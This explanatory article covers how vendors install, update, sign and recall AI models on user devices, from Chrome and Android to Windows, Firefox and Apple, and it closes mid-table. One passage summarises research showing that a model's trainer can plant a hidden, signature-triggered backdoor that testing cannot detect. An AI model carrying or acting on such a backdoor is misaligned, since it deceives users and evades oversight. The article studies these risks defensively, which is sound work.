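# Remote updates to AI models that run on user devices, and the control vendors keep

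## What makes up a local AI model and who can change it

An on-device model is an AI model that runs on the user's own computer or phone. It reaches the device as a file of learned numbers, called weights, which a program on the device uses to turn one piece of text into another, such as an article into a summary or a message into a suggested reply. Google says it has offered one such model, Gemini Nano, in its Chrome browser since 2024, as quoted in Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage*. The model takes up about 4 GB of disk space, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026). Microsoft, Apple and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, also supply on-device models.

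These files change after installation. The vendor (the organisation that supplies the software or model and runs its update servers) keeps an update channel open to each device. The channel consists of the servers, the cryptographic signing keys that let a device check where a file came from, and the code on the device that fetches and installs updates. Vendors have long used this channel to deliver security fixes, and they now also use it to deliver AI models and the smaller files that steer them.

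### Where the model runs

A hosted model stays on its supplier's machines. The customer sends text over the internet and gets text back. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), customers of GPT, Claude or Gemini control the prompt, the context and any guardrails around the call, while the provider keeps the weights, the updates and the logs.

Many installed programs work this way. A writing tool can have a desktop icon and window and still send every paragraph to a server. One product can also combine local and server computation. Mozilla's *Architecture* shows that Firefox's AI runtime has several backends that compute locally and one that calls a server. Google's *Gemini Nano* points Android developers to a tool that can route a request to a hosted Gemini model when the phone cannot run the local one.

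With an on-device model the calculation itself needs no server. Once the file is in place, summaries and smart replies work even in airplane mode, according to Google's *About Android AICore*. These are the main examples in late 2026:

- Chrome downloads Gemini Nano when a website or browser feature first needs it, and websites can then use it through built-in functions.
- On Android, a system service called AICore runs Gemini Nano on behalf of the apps on the phone.
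- Firefox's AI runtime fetches a particular model for each feature, such as one that writes descriptions of images in PDF files.
- Phi Silica is Microsoft's small language model for Windows, at first only for "Copilot+" PCs with a dedicated AI processor and now also for some machines with a suitable graphics card.
- Apple's on-device model comes with its operating systems, and Apple now makes it in two sizes, of 3 billion and 20 billion parameters (individual weights), beside three larger models that run on servers.
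- An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and keep, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, and the user chooses the program that runs it.

### One summary, part by part

A news site could offer Chrome users a button that summarises the article on the screen by calling a function named Summarizer.create(). Whether that function is available, and what it accepts, can depend on a feature flag, which is a named setting in the code that the vendor can turn on or off from a server. *Add On-Device Model Service FeatureParams for image and audio input*, a code change in Chromium, the open-source project on which Google bases Chrome, includes two true-or-false flags. One controls whether the on-device model accepts images, and the other controls whether it accepts audio.

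Chrome next needs the base model, the general model that the other parts specialise. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025) describes how the browser runs a small test on the graphics processor and then downloads a variant of Gemini Nano with either about 4 billion or about 2 billion parameters. Some weaker machines run the model on the CPU instead, and the rest get no model. So two users who press the same button may get summaries from different models. Island's *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026), an engineering post from a company that sells its own Chromium-based browser, reports that Microsoft's Edge, which is also built on Chromium, produces summaries with Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini.

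Some functions add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the base model for one task. Google gives the proofreading function as an example. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the base weights unchanged and adds a correction to them. If W is a d by k weight matrix in the model, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is small. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and a rank of 16, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, compared with about 4.2 million in W. The correction works only with the W it was trained on, so every new base model in Chrome needs new adapters.

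A general model also needs an instruction, which comes from a prompt template, a fixed text with slots where the browser inserts the article. Island's engineer found Chrome's summarising prompt in a file that Chrome downloads separately, outside the browser's source code. In the summarising feature's folder, the file that would normally hold a model was empty, but a configuration file described the model as "a skilled assistant that accurately summarizes content".

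That second file is an execution configuration, which holds the prompt templates, sampling settings and output rules for using a model. Chromium publishes the file's layout in *on_device_model_execution_config.proto* (2024). The file can also limit how many tokens (words or pieces of words) of input the model receives. Chrome cuts off anything over the limit, so the model may not receive the last paragraphs of a long article.

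The inference runtime is the program that loads the weights and computes the model's output. Chrome runs it in a separate process without network access. Its core is closed-source, so Island had to infer from the compiled binary what technology it uses. To generate each token of the summary, the runtime scores every token in the model's vocabulary, and the sampling settings determine how it chooses one. The top-k setting discards all but the k highest-scoring tokens. The temperature, T, divides the scores before the runtime turns them into probabilities, so a token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the first is 2.7 times as likely as the second at a temperature of 1 and 7.4 times as likely at 0.5, so lowering the temperature makes the summary more predictable. In Chromium's configuration, a feature's settings override the global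 defaults, and an individual session's settings override both.

The last component is the output filter, which controls what text reaches the user. In Chromium's code, a configuration can cap the length of the answer, require a set format, or include redaction rules. In *model_execution.proto*, a match with one type of redaction rule rejects the output outright. The interface in *on_device_model.mojom* (2023) can also attach safety scores between 0 and 1 to each piece of text as it arrives, with the scores computed over the whole response so far.

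Other systems divide the work similarly. Google's diagram of AICore shows input safety checks, feature configuration, a runtime with weights and adapters, and output safety checks, in that order. Mozilla's *Firefox AI Runtime* lists what Firefox gets from Mozilla's settings servers: the choice of model for each feature, runtime files, a list of permitted and forbidden download sources, word lists for filtering, and system prompts.

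### How often the parts change

*Windows 11 AI Component updates* (Windows Latest, 2026) found that Windows received new AI components every few weeks, including batches on 1 and 9 December 2025, with no detailed account of what had changed. Phi Silica alone is updated about as often. Microsoft's *KB5079266* (2026) brought a version for Intel-powered machines in February 2026, and the notice for the April version (Microsoft, 2026) lists a different update as the one it replaces, so there were at least three versions in about three months. Apple's model changes with the operating system. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, iOS 26.4 and iOS 27 each brought a new model, and iOS 26.4 also brought guardrails less likely to block harmless content.

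| Part | How often it tends to change | Who can change it on a vendor-managed system |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Every few weeks to every few months | Vendor |
| Adapter | With every new base model, and sometimes in between; Chrome looks for new ones daily | Vendor |
| Prompt template | Whenever the vendor publishes a new configuration, on no fixed calendar | Vendor; application developer for the app's own prompts |
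| Sampling settings | As for prompts, and potentially at every session | Vendor; application developer where the system allows it |
| Output filter | Occasionally, often together with a new model | Vendor; application developer where the system offers adjustable thresholds |
| Inference runtime | Usually with a new release of the browser or operating system; some Firefox runtime files arrive separately | Vendor |
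| Feature flag | Potentially any day, without a new version of the program | Vendor; sometimes an administrator or user |

### The four parties

The vendor appears in every row of the table, but three other parties have a say.

Application developers write the software that uses the model. On Windows, they can set how strictly Phi Silica's filter treats violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, and Microsoft's *Phi Silica transparency note* advises them to build their own kill switch in case of a safety problem. They have much less control over the model itself. For example, Apple tells developers to retest their prompts because the model changes when a person updates their device.

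An administrator manages machines for a company, school or public body, mostly by setting policies that override individual users' choices. One Chrome policy lets the browser download the model automatically if it is set to 0 or left unset, and forbids the download if it is set to 1. A security checklist, STIG Viewer's *Google Chrome Current Windows Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2025), has administrators verify that the value is 1.

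User control is mostly limited to accepting or removing whole models. Firefox has a page where users can delete models, though a deleted model comes back if they use a feature that requires it, as Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox* explains. According to Microsoft's note, users can remove Phi Silica on PCs without the dedicated AI processor, but the system manages it on Copilot+ PCs. This may be changing, as Pureinfotech's *Windows 11 is finally getting an uninstall button for AI models* reports an uninstall button for the model in the Windows settings.

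Whoever downloads an open-weight model controls everything about that copy afterwards, including whether to strip out the safety training, and also has to find and apply any patches, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out.

### Five powers

A party may be able to delete a model but not edit it, so it helps to divide control into five powers.

The power to install is the power to put a model, or part of one, on a device. In Chrome, Google has this power by default, because an administrator or user has to act to prevent the download.

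To alter is to replace or edit something already there. Vendors commonly use a staged rollout, sending a change to a small share of devices first and then to more if no fault appears. If a fault does appear, they can roll devices back to an earlier version. AICore keeps the old model beside the new one for up to three days to allow a rollback.

Observing a device means learning what it holds and what people do with it, from a version number to the full text of a prompt. Microsoft states that no prompts or outputs leave the device while Phi Silica is computing, and Google states that AICore keeps no record of either. However, Google lists "Allow feature and improve AI models" as the consumer default across Chrome's generative AI features, while browsers that a company manages through Google's cloud default to no such use of data. A stronger tool is remote attestation, in which hardware produces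 cryptographic proof of what software a device is running. Users can observe little. When a developer asked on a Chrome mailing list how to tell which model version was installed, the reply in Ellis and Steiner (2025) was that users would not notice an update and that Chrome deliberately hides the version from websites' code, although an internal diagnostic page does show it.

Disabling a feature or model means stopping it from running, though its files may stay on the disk. A remote shutdown, commonly called a kill switch, is when a vendor uses a flag or an update to disable a feature or model on users' devices.

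Recalling a model means removing it from a device after it has been delivered. Chrome does this when an administrator's policy turns the feature off, when disk space runs low, or when the device has failed other eligibility criteria for 30 days. According to Google, Chrome can delete the model in the middle of a session, even while prompts are still running.

### Local computation and local control

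A firm that runs an open-weight model on its own server has more or less full control over it, but a firm that uses Gemini Nano in Chrome doesn't control the model's updates unless someone has blocked them. Guides for businesses often treat a local model as one that its owner controls. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) defines local models as those that run on a company's own infrastructure or directly on end devices, which includes Gemini Nano. It says these models give "full control over the model, including updates, configuration, and scaling".

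A summary depends on the article and on the parts described above: weights, adapter, prompt, sampling settings, filter, runtime and flags. Running the model locally determines which chip does the calculation, but not who chooses those parts. Anyone who can replace the prompt or the weights can change the summary without seeing the article.

Chung and Badhe (2026), who both work for Google, make this argument about privacy in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*. They accept that local inference reduces routine data transfers, but write that it "answers only where computation occurs". Their model of an AI feature treats updates, feature flags and administrators' policies as a separate control point. They propose repeating the same tests after each change to these, and would count an unexplained expansion in what the assistant reads, keeps or may send as "governance drift", even if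 the model never leaves the device. They also graded public documentation on accountability and the handling of changes. They graded both local-model interfaces in their sample, Apple's and AICore's, "undetermined" because the documents did not establish who answers for the feature or reviews its changes. They examined only documents, so the companies may have better controls internally.

An update can even change how a vendor words its promise about where data is processed. That Privacy Guy's *Google quietly removes on-device AI privacy claim*, a critic's blog post, compares two versions of Chrome's settings page. The older version described models that run on the device "without sending your data to Google servers", and the newer one drops those words. The critic suspects that the claim was inaccurate, that the design is going to change, or that lawyers were being cautious. The screenshots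 don't show which explanation is right, and they are not evidence that the model has sent any data to Google.

A vendor can control a model that runs on a user's device, and this is easiest to see when one model family comes in both open and vendor-managed versions. Google's *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* calls Gemma 4, an open model, the foundation of Gemini Nano 4. Android Authority's *Want Google's smartest Gemini features?* (2026) lists the Pixel 11 among the seven phones that support Gemini Nano 4. A Pixel 11 owner could run a downloaded Gemma 4 file on a laptop and Gemini Nano 4 on the phone. Google can replace the model on the phone in the background, but the file on the laptop stays the same until the owner replaces it.

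## How an update is delivered and authenticated

The device's browser or operating system usually starts an update by contacting the vendor's servers on a timer. If a newer version is available, the software downloads it, verifies that it is authentic and installs it. Without this verification, anyone who could interfere with the connection, such as the operator of a café's wifi network, could install their own model.

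The check relies on hashes and signatures. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same 32 bytes. The vendor creates a digital signature with a private key that it keeps secret. The device checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures.

### One update in Chrome, step by step

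Google updates some parts of Chrome, called components, without releasing a new version of the browser. These components include on-device models, and code in Chromium (2025) reads the progress of a model download from the component updater. According to Chromium's *Component Updater*, Chrome registers its components around when it starts and begins checking for updates six minutes later.

Chrome sends its request in the Omaha format, which Chromium documents in a draft of version 4.0. The request lists each component and its installed version, along with the operating system, the processor's capabilities, the memory in whole gibibytes and whether a company manages the machine. The request carries no permanent identifier. To count users, the server sends each device the current date, and the device returns that date with its next request. The returned date distinguishes a device's first request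 of the week from a repeat without identifying the device.

The server replies with a manifest. If there is an update, the manifest gives the new version number and one or more sets of instructions. A download instruction includes the file's size, the SHA-256 hash that identifies it, and the addresses to try, in order. Other instructions tell Chrome to decompress the file or use it to patch a saved older copy. If one set of instructions fails, Chrome tries the next.

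Version numbers have up to four parts, which the software compares from left to right. Version 2025.8.10.2 would be newer than 2025.8.8.1141, because the first parts that differ are 10 and 8. A device that allows rollback to an older version has to state this in its request. By default, rollback is not allowed.

An attacker who could forge the manifest could choose what Chrome downloads, so Google signs it. The method, which Chromium's *Client Update Protocol (CUP)* sets out, also prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine reply and sends it again months later. Chrome attaches a random number of at least 256 bits to each request and computes

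h = SHA-256(request ‖ key number ‖ random number),

where ‖ means joining end to end. The server computes the same h and signs the reply together with it. Chrome checks the signature with a public key that Google built into the program. A recorded reply comes with the h of an earlier request, so it fails the check. Chromium states that this protects the updater even if an attacker has broken TLS, the encryption behind secure web connections. CUP itself hides nothing, so if the messages travel unencrypted, others on the network can read them.

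Google changes the key pair every year. The server has to keep all the old private keys, because an old copy of Chrome has only the public key it was built with. One reason for changing keys is a weakness in ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number, k. For a message with hash z, the signature consists of a number r, which depends on k, and a number s = (z + rd)/k, where d is the private key and all arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. If the server uses the same k for two messages, anyone who has both signatures can work out k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂), and then the private key, d = (s₁k − z₁)/r. Newer code from Chromium (2026) also accepts ML-DSA-44, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

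Chrome can then download the file over plain HTTP, which is unencrypted. The logs in That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* show a 7 MB control file for the on-device model arriving this way in April 2026, but they don't show how the weights travelled. Plain HTTP lets intermediate servers keep copies, so a school with 500 laptops could download a 4 GB model once instead of transferring 2,000 GB.

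Google has applied the same reasoning to the update check. A 2016 code change, Chromium's *Allow fallback from https to http for component update checks*, lets the check fall back to plain HTTP, on the grounds that the signing protocol already guarantees its integrity. This reduces privacy somewhat, because anyone watching the connection can see which component a machine is fetching. Developers can mark a component as requiring encryption, as the installer code in Chromium (2014) shows.

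Once the file arrives, Chrome compares its size and hash with the manifest, then checks another signature, on the package itself. Components come as CRX files, which are signed ZIP archives. In Chromium's definition of the format, the signature covers the entire archive and part of the header. Chrome's code contains the SHA-256 hash of each component's public key, so an attacker can't substitute a different key. Someone who stole the manifest key could hide an update from Chrome or direct it to an old package, but would still need the package key to install new weights.

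That Privacy Guy's post reconstructs the final steps from macOS's log of file changes. At 16:47 on 24 April 2026, Chrome unpacked the weights and their execution configuration into a temporary folder. At the same time, it unpacked a routine security update, a list of revoked certificates. At 16:53, it moved the model into a folder named after its version, 2025.8.8.1141. Chrome's records also show one attempt to validate the model. In general, a component's installer checks that the folder contains a working installation before the rest of Chrome starts using it.

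Chrome then sends the server a report with the old and new versions, the download address, whether the update succeeded, and any error code. Google can use these reports to estimate how far a new version has spread.

### Firefox's signed records

Mozilla signs a short list describing the files, and Firefox checks them against it. Mozilla's *Remote Settings* describes a service that sends the browser small records, either after a push notification or every 24 hours. A record can give a file's address, hash and size. Firefox downloads the file separately, then checks its size and SHA-256 hash.

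The signature covers a collection of records and the time of its last change. Test code from Mozilla includes a file's location, hash and size among the data prepared for signing. An attacker who alters the file must also change the hash to match, which invalidates the signature. According to Mozilla's *Content Signature*, Firefox accepts the signature only if its certificate leads back to Mozilla's root certificate, which the browser recognises by a stored hash.

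Mozilla also requires a second person to approve a change before users' browsers receive it. In the workflow that Mozilla's *What is Remote Settings?* describes, an editor makes the change and requests a review, and a reviewer can preview the result in a real browser before approving it.

According to Mozilla, the weights come by a different route, from a model hub run by Mozilla or by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Firefox checks whether its stored copy is current using the model's revision, the file size and a version label from the server. Mozilla mentions no signed hash for the weights in its description, so their integrity seems to depend on the hub and the connection to it.

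Signature checks can also conflict with offline use. Firefox's translation feature runs models on the device and is meant to work without a connection, but checking the signatures on its files required one. In the bug report *Verify content signatures for RemoteSettings attachments, but allow for offline support*, gregtatum wrote that the feature would skip the check for now. The report was still open about two years later. Unless a developer turns the option on, Firefox also doesn't recheck the signature on stored records each time it reads them, because that slows the browser down. Malicious software already on the computer might therefore be able to edit the records.

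### What a signature leaves unproved

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. Vendors sometimes sign faulty updates, so a valid signature doesn't show that the file is any good.

It also doesn't show that everyone received the same file. Vendors have ordinary reasons to send different files. Chrome, for example, has two sizes of Gemini Nano. In the Omaha protocol, the server answers each device separately and can assign it to a named group, called a cohort. A component can also send extra attributes, which the server may use to apply special update rules.

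Firefox's design makes targeting easier to see. Mozilla can target a record by language, version range or random sample of users, but the browser applies these rules after it has downloaded the list of records. A researcher with an ordinary copy of Firefox can therefore read rules meant for other people. The researcher would not see a separate list if Mozilla signed one and sent it to only one other network address.

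A basic signature does not expire. A two-year-old model with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker may be able to pass it off as the latest version.

### The Update Framework

The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for update systems designed to stay secure even if an attacker controls the download servers or has stolen some of the signing keys. Work on it began in late 2009 and drew on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF doesn't depend on what the files contain, so it can protect model weights as well as programs. It divides signing among four roles.

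| Role | What its keys sign | Where the keys should be |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of trusted keys for every role | Offline |
| Targets | The hashes and sizes of the files | Offline |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all current targets lists | Offline |
| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, with an expiry date | Online |

A device starts with a trusted copy of the root file, which came with the software. It updates that file, then fetches the timestamp, the snapshot and the targets list in turn, checking each one before it goes on. Finally, it downloads the update and compares its hash with the one in the targets list.

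TUF's main defence against key theft is threshold signing, in which a role has several keys and the device requires signatures from a minimum number of them. Suppose the root role has five keys and needs three, and each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three is

10(0.01)³(0.99)² + 5(0.01)⁴(0.99) + (0.01)⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a single key. The benefit is much smaller if all five keys are in the same safe.

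To replace a stolen root key, the vendor publishes a new root file signed by enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. If version 1 needs two signatures and version 2 needs three, version 2 must carry at least two from the old set and three from the new set. A laptop that has been unused for years can catch up by processing every intermediate version in order. But if thieves take enough root keys to meet the signature threshold, safe recovery is "nearly impossible", according to the specification.

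The device remembers the version numbers it has accepted and rejects lower ones to prevent attackers from replaying old versions. This makes possible what The Update Framework calls a fast-forward attack, in which an attacker with enough stolen keys raises the version number so far that every genuine update looks old. When the vendor replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, devices delete their stored timestamp and snapshot files and can then accept normal version numbers again.

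Expiry dates limit how long an attacker can withhold an update undetected. If the timestamp file expires after a day, an attacker who keeps serving old files can hide a new release for about a day before the device reports a problem. The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process regularly signs a new file. Someone who stole the key could make an old snapshot look fresh until the snapshot expired, but couldn't add a file. An attacker who controls the connection can still block updates, and TUF only ensures that the device detects this.

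Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from an open-source signing project, calls this regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Chrome instead gets fresh replies by putting a random number in each request, so Google's server has to sign every reply individually, whereas TUF's signed files can be hosted on any number of untrusted servers.

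None of these roles protects users from the vendor, because a company that holds enough of the keys can sign one update for the public and a different one for a single person.

### Apple, the FBI and compelled updates

A government may also order a vendor to sign software. In December 2015, two people killed 14 others in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI later recovered an iPhone 5c that one of the attackers had used for work. The county that owned the phone agreed to a search, but investigators didn't have the passcode. The phone imposed longer and longer delays between guesses, and it might erase its data after ten wrong ones.

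On 16 February 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help the FBI. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders in support of their other powers. Apple was to supply software that bypassed the erase function, removed the added delays and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. The phone took about 80 milliseconds to process a guess, so trying all 10,000 four-digit codes would have taken about 13 minutes. The FBI needed Apple because iPhones only accept system software with Apple's signature.

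The order proposed tying the software to this one phone through its unique identifier. Apple's normal update process is already similar. Its server signs each installation of iOS for a particular chip and includes a random number, which stops people from reusing an old signature to install an old version. This also gives Apple a convenient way to sign software for a single device.

The government argued that its request covered one phone, whose owner had consented, and that Apple could keep the software on its own premises. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and argued that a court couldn't force it to write code and that similar demands would follow. The software could probably have been restricted to that one phone, since changing the identifier in the file would have invalidated the signature. Apple's worry about precedent was reasonable, because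 a court that could order one such file could order others. The Manhattan district attorney's office alone had about 175 locked devices at the time.

The courts never settled the question. On 29 February, James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused to make Apple unlock an iPhone in a drug case. On 28 March, the government said it had got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped its request. Neither case led to an appeals court ruling.

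The FBI had physical possession of that phone. With a remote update channel, a vendor could deliver a special file, such as an adapter or a prompt for an AI model, to a phone that its owner was still using, and the file would have a valid signature. The vendor would first have to identify the right device. This is harder in a system like Omaha, where requests carry no permanent identifier, though the server still receives the network address each request comes from.

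### Transparency logs

One proposed remedy is a transparency log, a public list that anyone can check for deleted or altered entries. Google engineers developed the approach for website certificates, and in 2013 it became an experimental internet standard called Certificate Transparency. For software updates, the vendor would add the hash of every release to the log, and devices would reject any file whose hash wasn't listed.

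A device can check one entry without having the whole log. The log's operator hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until only one hash, the root, is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. The operator signs the root, which would change if any entry changed.

Take a log with eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, and a device that wants to check entry 3. The device computes that entry's hash, h₃, from the file it has received. The log then supplies three other hashes: h₂, the combined hash of entries 0 and 1 (h₀₁), and the combined hash of entries 4 to 7 (h₄₋₇). The device computes

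h₂₃ = H(h₂ ‖ h₃)
h₀₋₃ = H(h₀₁ ‖ h₂₃)
root = H(h₀₋₃ ‖ h₄₋₇)

and compares the result with the signed root. (Real logs also add a marker before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.) The three supplied hashes are called an inclusion proof. Each further hash doubles the number of entries that a proof can cover. A log with 2²⁰ entries, or about one million, needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that makes 640 bytes, while a list of all the entries' hashes would take up about 34 MB.

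As the log grows, its operator can provide a similar proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. A dishonest operator might keep two trees and show one of them only to the victim. To prevent this, devices can require signatures from several independent organisations called witnesses, which sign each new root after checking that it extends the last one they saw.

If the phone had accepted only software whose hash was in a public log, Apple could still have complied with the 2016 court order, but it would have had to publish the hash of the special software. Outsiders might not have recognized the entry, because a hash doesn't show what a file contains. Entries for AI models are even harder to identify, because a vendor may have many legitimate files for different processors, languages and tasks. People who monitor the log need a way to match each entry to a published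 release, and ideally a copy of the file.

### Logs and model signing in practice

Google has kept a public log of system images for its Pixel phones since 2021, and owners can check their own phones against it. Each entry identifies the operating system as Google shipped it, so it doesn't cover model weights the phone downloads later as a separate file.

Apple applies a stricter rule to Private Cloud Compute, the servers it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the device. Apple publishes cryptographic measurements of the server software in a log, and users' devices send requests only to servers whose software is listed there.

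Sigstore, the project behind the post on TUF, runs a public log of signatures called Rekor. In October 2025 it released a second version that is simpler and costs less to run. Publishers can also use Rekor for AI models. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, working with Google, Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A large model can consist of dozens of files, so the tool hashes each one, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Verifying the model against the manifest also detects missing files. A publisher can sign with its own key or through Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate for an account and records the signature in Rekor. Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue in 2025.

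Model signing is especially useful for open-weight models, which people often get from someone other than the original developer. But many people shrink a model by storing its weights with fewer bits. This changes the hashes, so the developer's signature no longer matches, and users have to trust whoever made the smaller version.

### Why a log can't show how a model behaves

With open-source software, people can go beyond comparing hashes by reading the source code, compiling it themselves and checking that they get the same file. Mozilla says people should be able to do this with the WebAssembly versions of Firefox's inference runtime.

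Reproducing a model's weights isn't a practical way for an outsider to check them. The outsider would need the training data and a great deal of computing power, and even then, small differences in the order of the arithmetic would usually produce different numbers. Reading billions of weights also doesn't tell a person what the model will write, although researchers can interpret parts of some models.

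Testing helps, but it covers only a tiny share of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁴ different ten-token prompts. Someone could also train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the trainer of a classifier can hide a backdoor that no efficient test of its inputs and outputs will find. One of their constructions uses a digital signature as the trigger.

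A log lets people share test results. If researchers find a problem in a model's weights, anyone whose device holds a file with the same hash can tell that they have the same weights. The log would also have to cover prompts, adapters and output filters to account for differences in those files.

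## Replacing model weights and adapters

When a vendor updates an on-device model, it usually sends a complete new weights file. Once the file passes its signature and hash checks, the device switches to the new model and eventually deletes the old one. Vendors differ in what starts the download, how long the device keeps the old file, and how much they tell the user. Adapters make updates harder because each one works with a particular version of the base model.

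### From download to deletion in Chrome

Chrome normally starts downloading Gemini Nano when a website first calls a function such as Summarizer.create(). According to Google (2024), the person must also have clicked, tapped or pressed a key on the page. Websites can call another function, availability(), to check whether the model is ready. Google notes that this call can also start the download if a new user profile has just started up and Chrome's scam detection, which uses the same model, is active.

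The computer needs more than 4 GB of graphics memory, or 16 GB of ordinary memory and four processor cores. It also needs an unmetered internet connection and 22 GB of free disk space, though Android Authority reported about 20 GB in August 2026. By either figure, Chrome requires about five times as much space as the installed model occupies.

If the computer passes, Chrome uses its graphics test to choose between the larger and smaller variants. The download continues if the user closes the tab that started it. If they close the browser, the download resumes at the next start, if that is within 30 days. A log published by That Privacy Guy shows Chrome downloading the weights while the open tab was doing something unrelated, which these rules allow. Chrome downloads an adapter with the base model only if the function needs one.

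After installation, Chrome checks for a new base model each time the browser starts and for new adapters every day. By this description, a person who leaves Chrome open for three weeks gets daily adapter checks but no base model check until they restart the browser.

Chrome downloads each new version of the base model in full, which takes about 11 minutes for a 4 GB file at 50 megabits per second. Its updater can patch an older copy of a file, but Google doesn't use patches here because the weights can differ a lot between versions and patching such large files can be slow. A patch saves data when most of a file stays the same, but further training can shift most of a model's weights slightly, leaving few long stretches of the file unchanged.

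The old model keeps working during the download, so the computer temporarily needs room for both, or about 8 GB. Chrome skips the initial disk space check if a model is already installed. When the new model is ready, Chrome switches to it without downtime, which developers call hot swapping, and uses it for all later calls. A person who summarises two articles in one sitting could therefore get summaries from two different models, and the website can't request the old one.

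Google says only that it releases updates "on a regular basis", but the models' version numbers may be dates. In August 2025, a reply to Leung's *where is the Optimization Guide On Device Model component?* (2025) gave the installed version as 2025.06.30.1229. The computer in That Privacy Guy's log received version 2025.8.8.1141 in April 2026. If the numbers are dates, that model was more than eight months old when it arrived, although other hardware may have received newer ones. A larger change may be coming, as PiunikaWeb (2026) found a setting that refers to Gemma 4 in Canary, Chrome's experimental edition, in June 2026.

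Chrome can delete the model because of low disk space, an administrator's policy, or 30 days in which the eligibility criteria aren't met. Those criteria can include use of the model, so someone who tries the summary button once may lose the model a month later. Chrome doesn't download the model again until there is another create() call, even if it deleted the model mid-session. It keeps the adapters for another 30 days, which saves a download only if the same version of the base model is reinstalled.

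### How four other systems replace models

On Android, AICore keeps the old model for up to three days after an update, which Google says is why AICore's storage use sometimes rises. If the new model has an error, the phone can switch back to the old one immediately, without downloading gigabytes again.

Three days is long enough to catch a model that crashes or fails to load, but it may be too short to catch one that has started leaving people's names out of summaries. By the time anyone notices, the old file may be gone, and Google would have to send it again. Update systems commonly reject lower version numbers, so a vendor can give the old weights a higher number and release them as an update.

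AICore is an app that gets its own updates. jetstream.blog's *Google Pixel* (2026) recorded two releases four days apart, on 5 and 9 February 2026, and Google hadn't disclosed what the second contained. The releases aren't evidence that the weights changed, because the app and the model are separate files.

Windows has a more formal system, in which Microsoft updates AI components through Windows Update, separately from the main feature updates (Microsoft, *Windows Copilot+ AI components*). The Phi Silica language model has separate packages for Intel, AMD and Qualcomm chips, each with its own notice. For example, Microsoft's *KB5124880* (2026) covers version 1.2608.951.0 for Intel, where 2608 matches the year and month, August 2026. The April version for AMD is 1.2604.515.0 (Microsoft, *KB5090933*, 2026).

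Windows downloads and installs these packages automatically if the computer already has the latest cumulative update. Each package appears by name and number in the Update history, so users can see that the model has changed, but they learn almost nothing about how. The Intel notice calls its package "a new release", and Microsoft's *KB5096568*, for Qualcomm, mentions "improvements" without listing them.

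An early copy of Microsoft's release list shows new versions of Phi Silica on 25 April, 28 May and 26 June 2025. In June, the package for one of the three chip makers had a higher version number than the other two, so up-to-date computers may still have had different versions. By August 2026 the list had 62 entries for Phi Silica, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11 ships nine AI components, you can delete one*. This is about 20 per chip maker, or slightly more than one a month since spring 2025.

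The notices don't give Phi Silica's size or explain how to return to an earlier version. Windows Latest found that the offline installers for monthly Windows updates had grown from less than 800 MB to between 4 and 5 GB. These installers include the AI models even if the computer can't run them. In a test build of Windows, Pureinfotech found a settings page that lists each model's version, size and installation date.

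Mozilla can replace a model in Firefox by changing one field. Its *Models management* explains that entering a new revision in a feature's record on the settings server triggers a new download without any change to Firefox's code. *Verify that we can update model versions*, by tarek, records a test on the live system in which Mozilla's engineers changed the revision for the model that describes images in PDF files, used the feature, and checked that Firefox had fetched the new version.

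Firefox reads the record when a person uses the feature, so people who never use it don't download its model. The model consists of several files, including the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers that the weights take as input. New weights with an old tokenizer could produce nonsense, because the same number might stand for a different word. In a Mozilla bug report, a developer worried that Firefox might delete the old model and then fail to download part of the new one. The developer's solution was to delete the old files only after the whole update had succeeded.

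Mozilla lists the current revisions on a public page. It could presumably undo an update by restoring the earlier revision in the record, and Firefox would then fetch the old files again.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni et al., 2026) counts at least three changes to Apple's on-device model between mid-2025 and June 2026. Because the model comes with the operating system, someone who postpones a system update keeps the old model but misses any security fixes in the update. To get the old model back after updating, they would have to reinstall the older system, which an iPhone accepts only if Apple still signs that version.

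| System | What starts an update | Frequency | Size | Rollback | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A check when the browser starts | "Regular"; one version may have lasted eight months | About 4 GB, always a full file | None documented | Version number on an internal diagnostic page |
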